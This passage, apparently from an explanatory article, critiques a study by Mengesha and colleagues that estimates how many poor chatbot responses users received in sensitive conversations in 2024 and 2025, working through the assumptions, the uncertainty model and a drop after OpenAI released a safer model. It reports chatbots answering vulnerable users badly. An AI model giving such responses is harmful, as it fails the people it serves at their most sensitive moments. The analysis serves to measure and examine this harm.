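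The increase in poor responses is somewhat more reliable than the estimated total of 4 million. Both assume that 0.15% of users had a relevant conversation in any given week of either year. If the true share was 0.3% in both years, both totals double, but the 2025 total is still 1.7 times the 2024 total. However, OpenAI published the 0.15% figure only in October 2025, so it may not apply to 2024. If the share was 0.1% throughout 2024 and 0.15% throughout 2025, the 2024 total drops to 1.6 million and the 2025 total is 2.5 times as large.

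Neither error would change the finding that chatbots became safer per conversation. The number of relevant conversations cancels out of that calculation, leaving only the share of poor responses. The finding so depends on OpenAI's tests of its own models, and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved just as much.

The researchers describe how an error that affects both years equally cancels, but their calculation of uncertainty leaves this out. They gave harm a margin of error of a factor of two and the number of conversations a factor of 1.5, then drew the errors for each year independently. They put the probability that use was rising while harm per conversation fell at 58.6%, after deliberately reducing it to account for uncertainty about the direction of each trend. Without that reduction it would be about 82%, and higher still if they had let the errors shared between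 years cancel.

Trends also depend on where one period ends and the next begins. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period, and their figures for 2025 contain one. The comparison of whole years shows harm increasing, but by the same method, poor responses fell by about four-fifths in the second half of 2025, from roughly 140,000 a week in July, before OpenAI released a safer model, to 29,000 a week in December.
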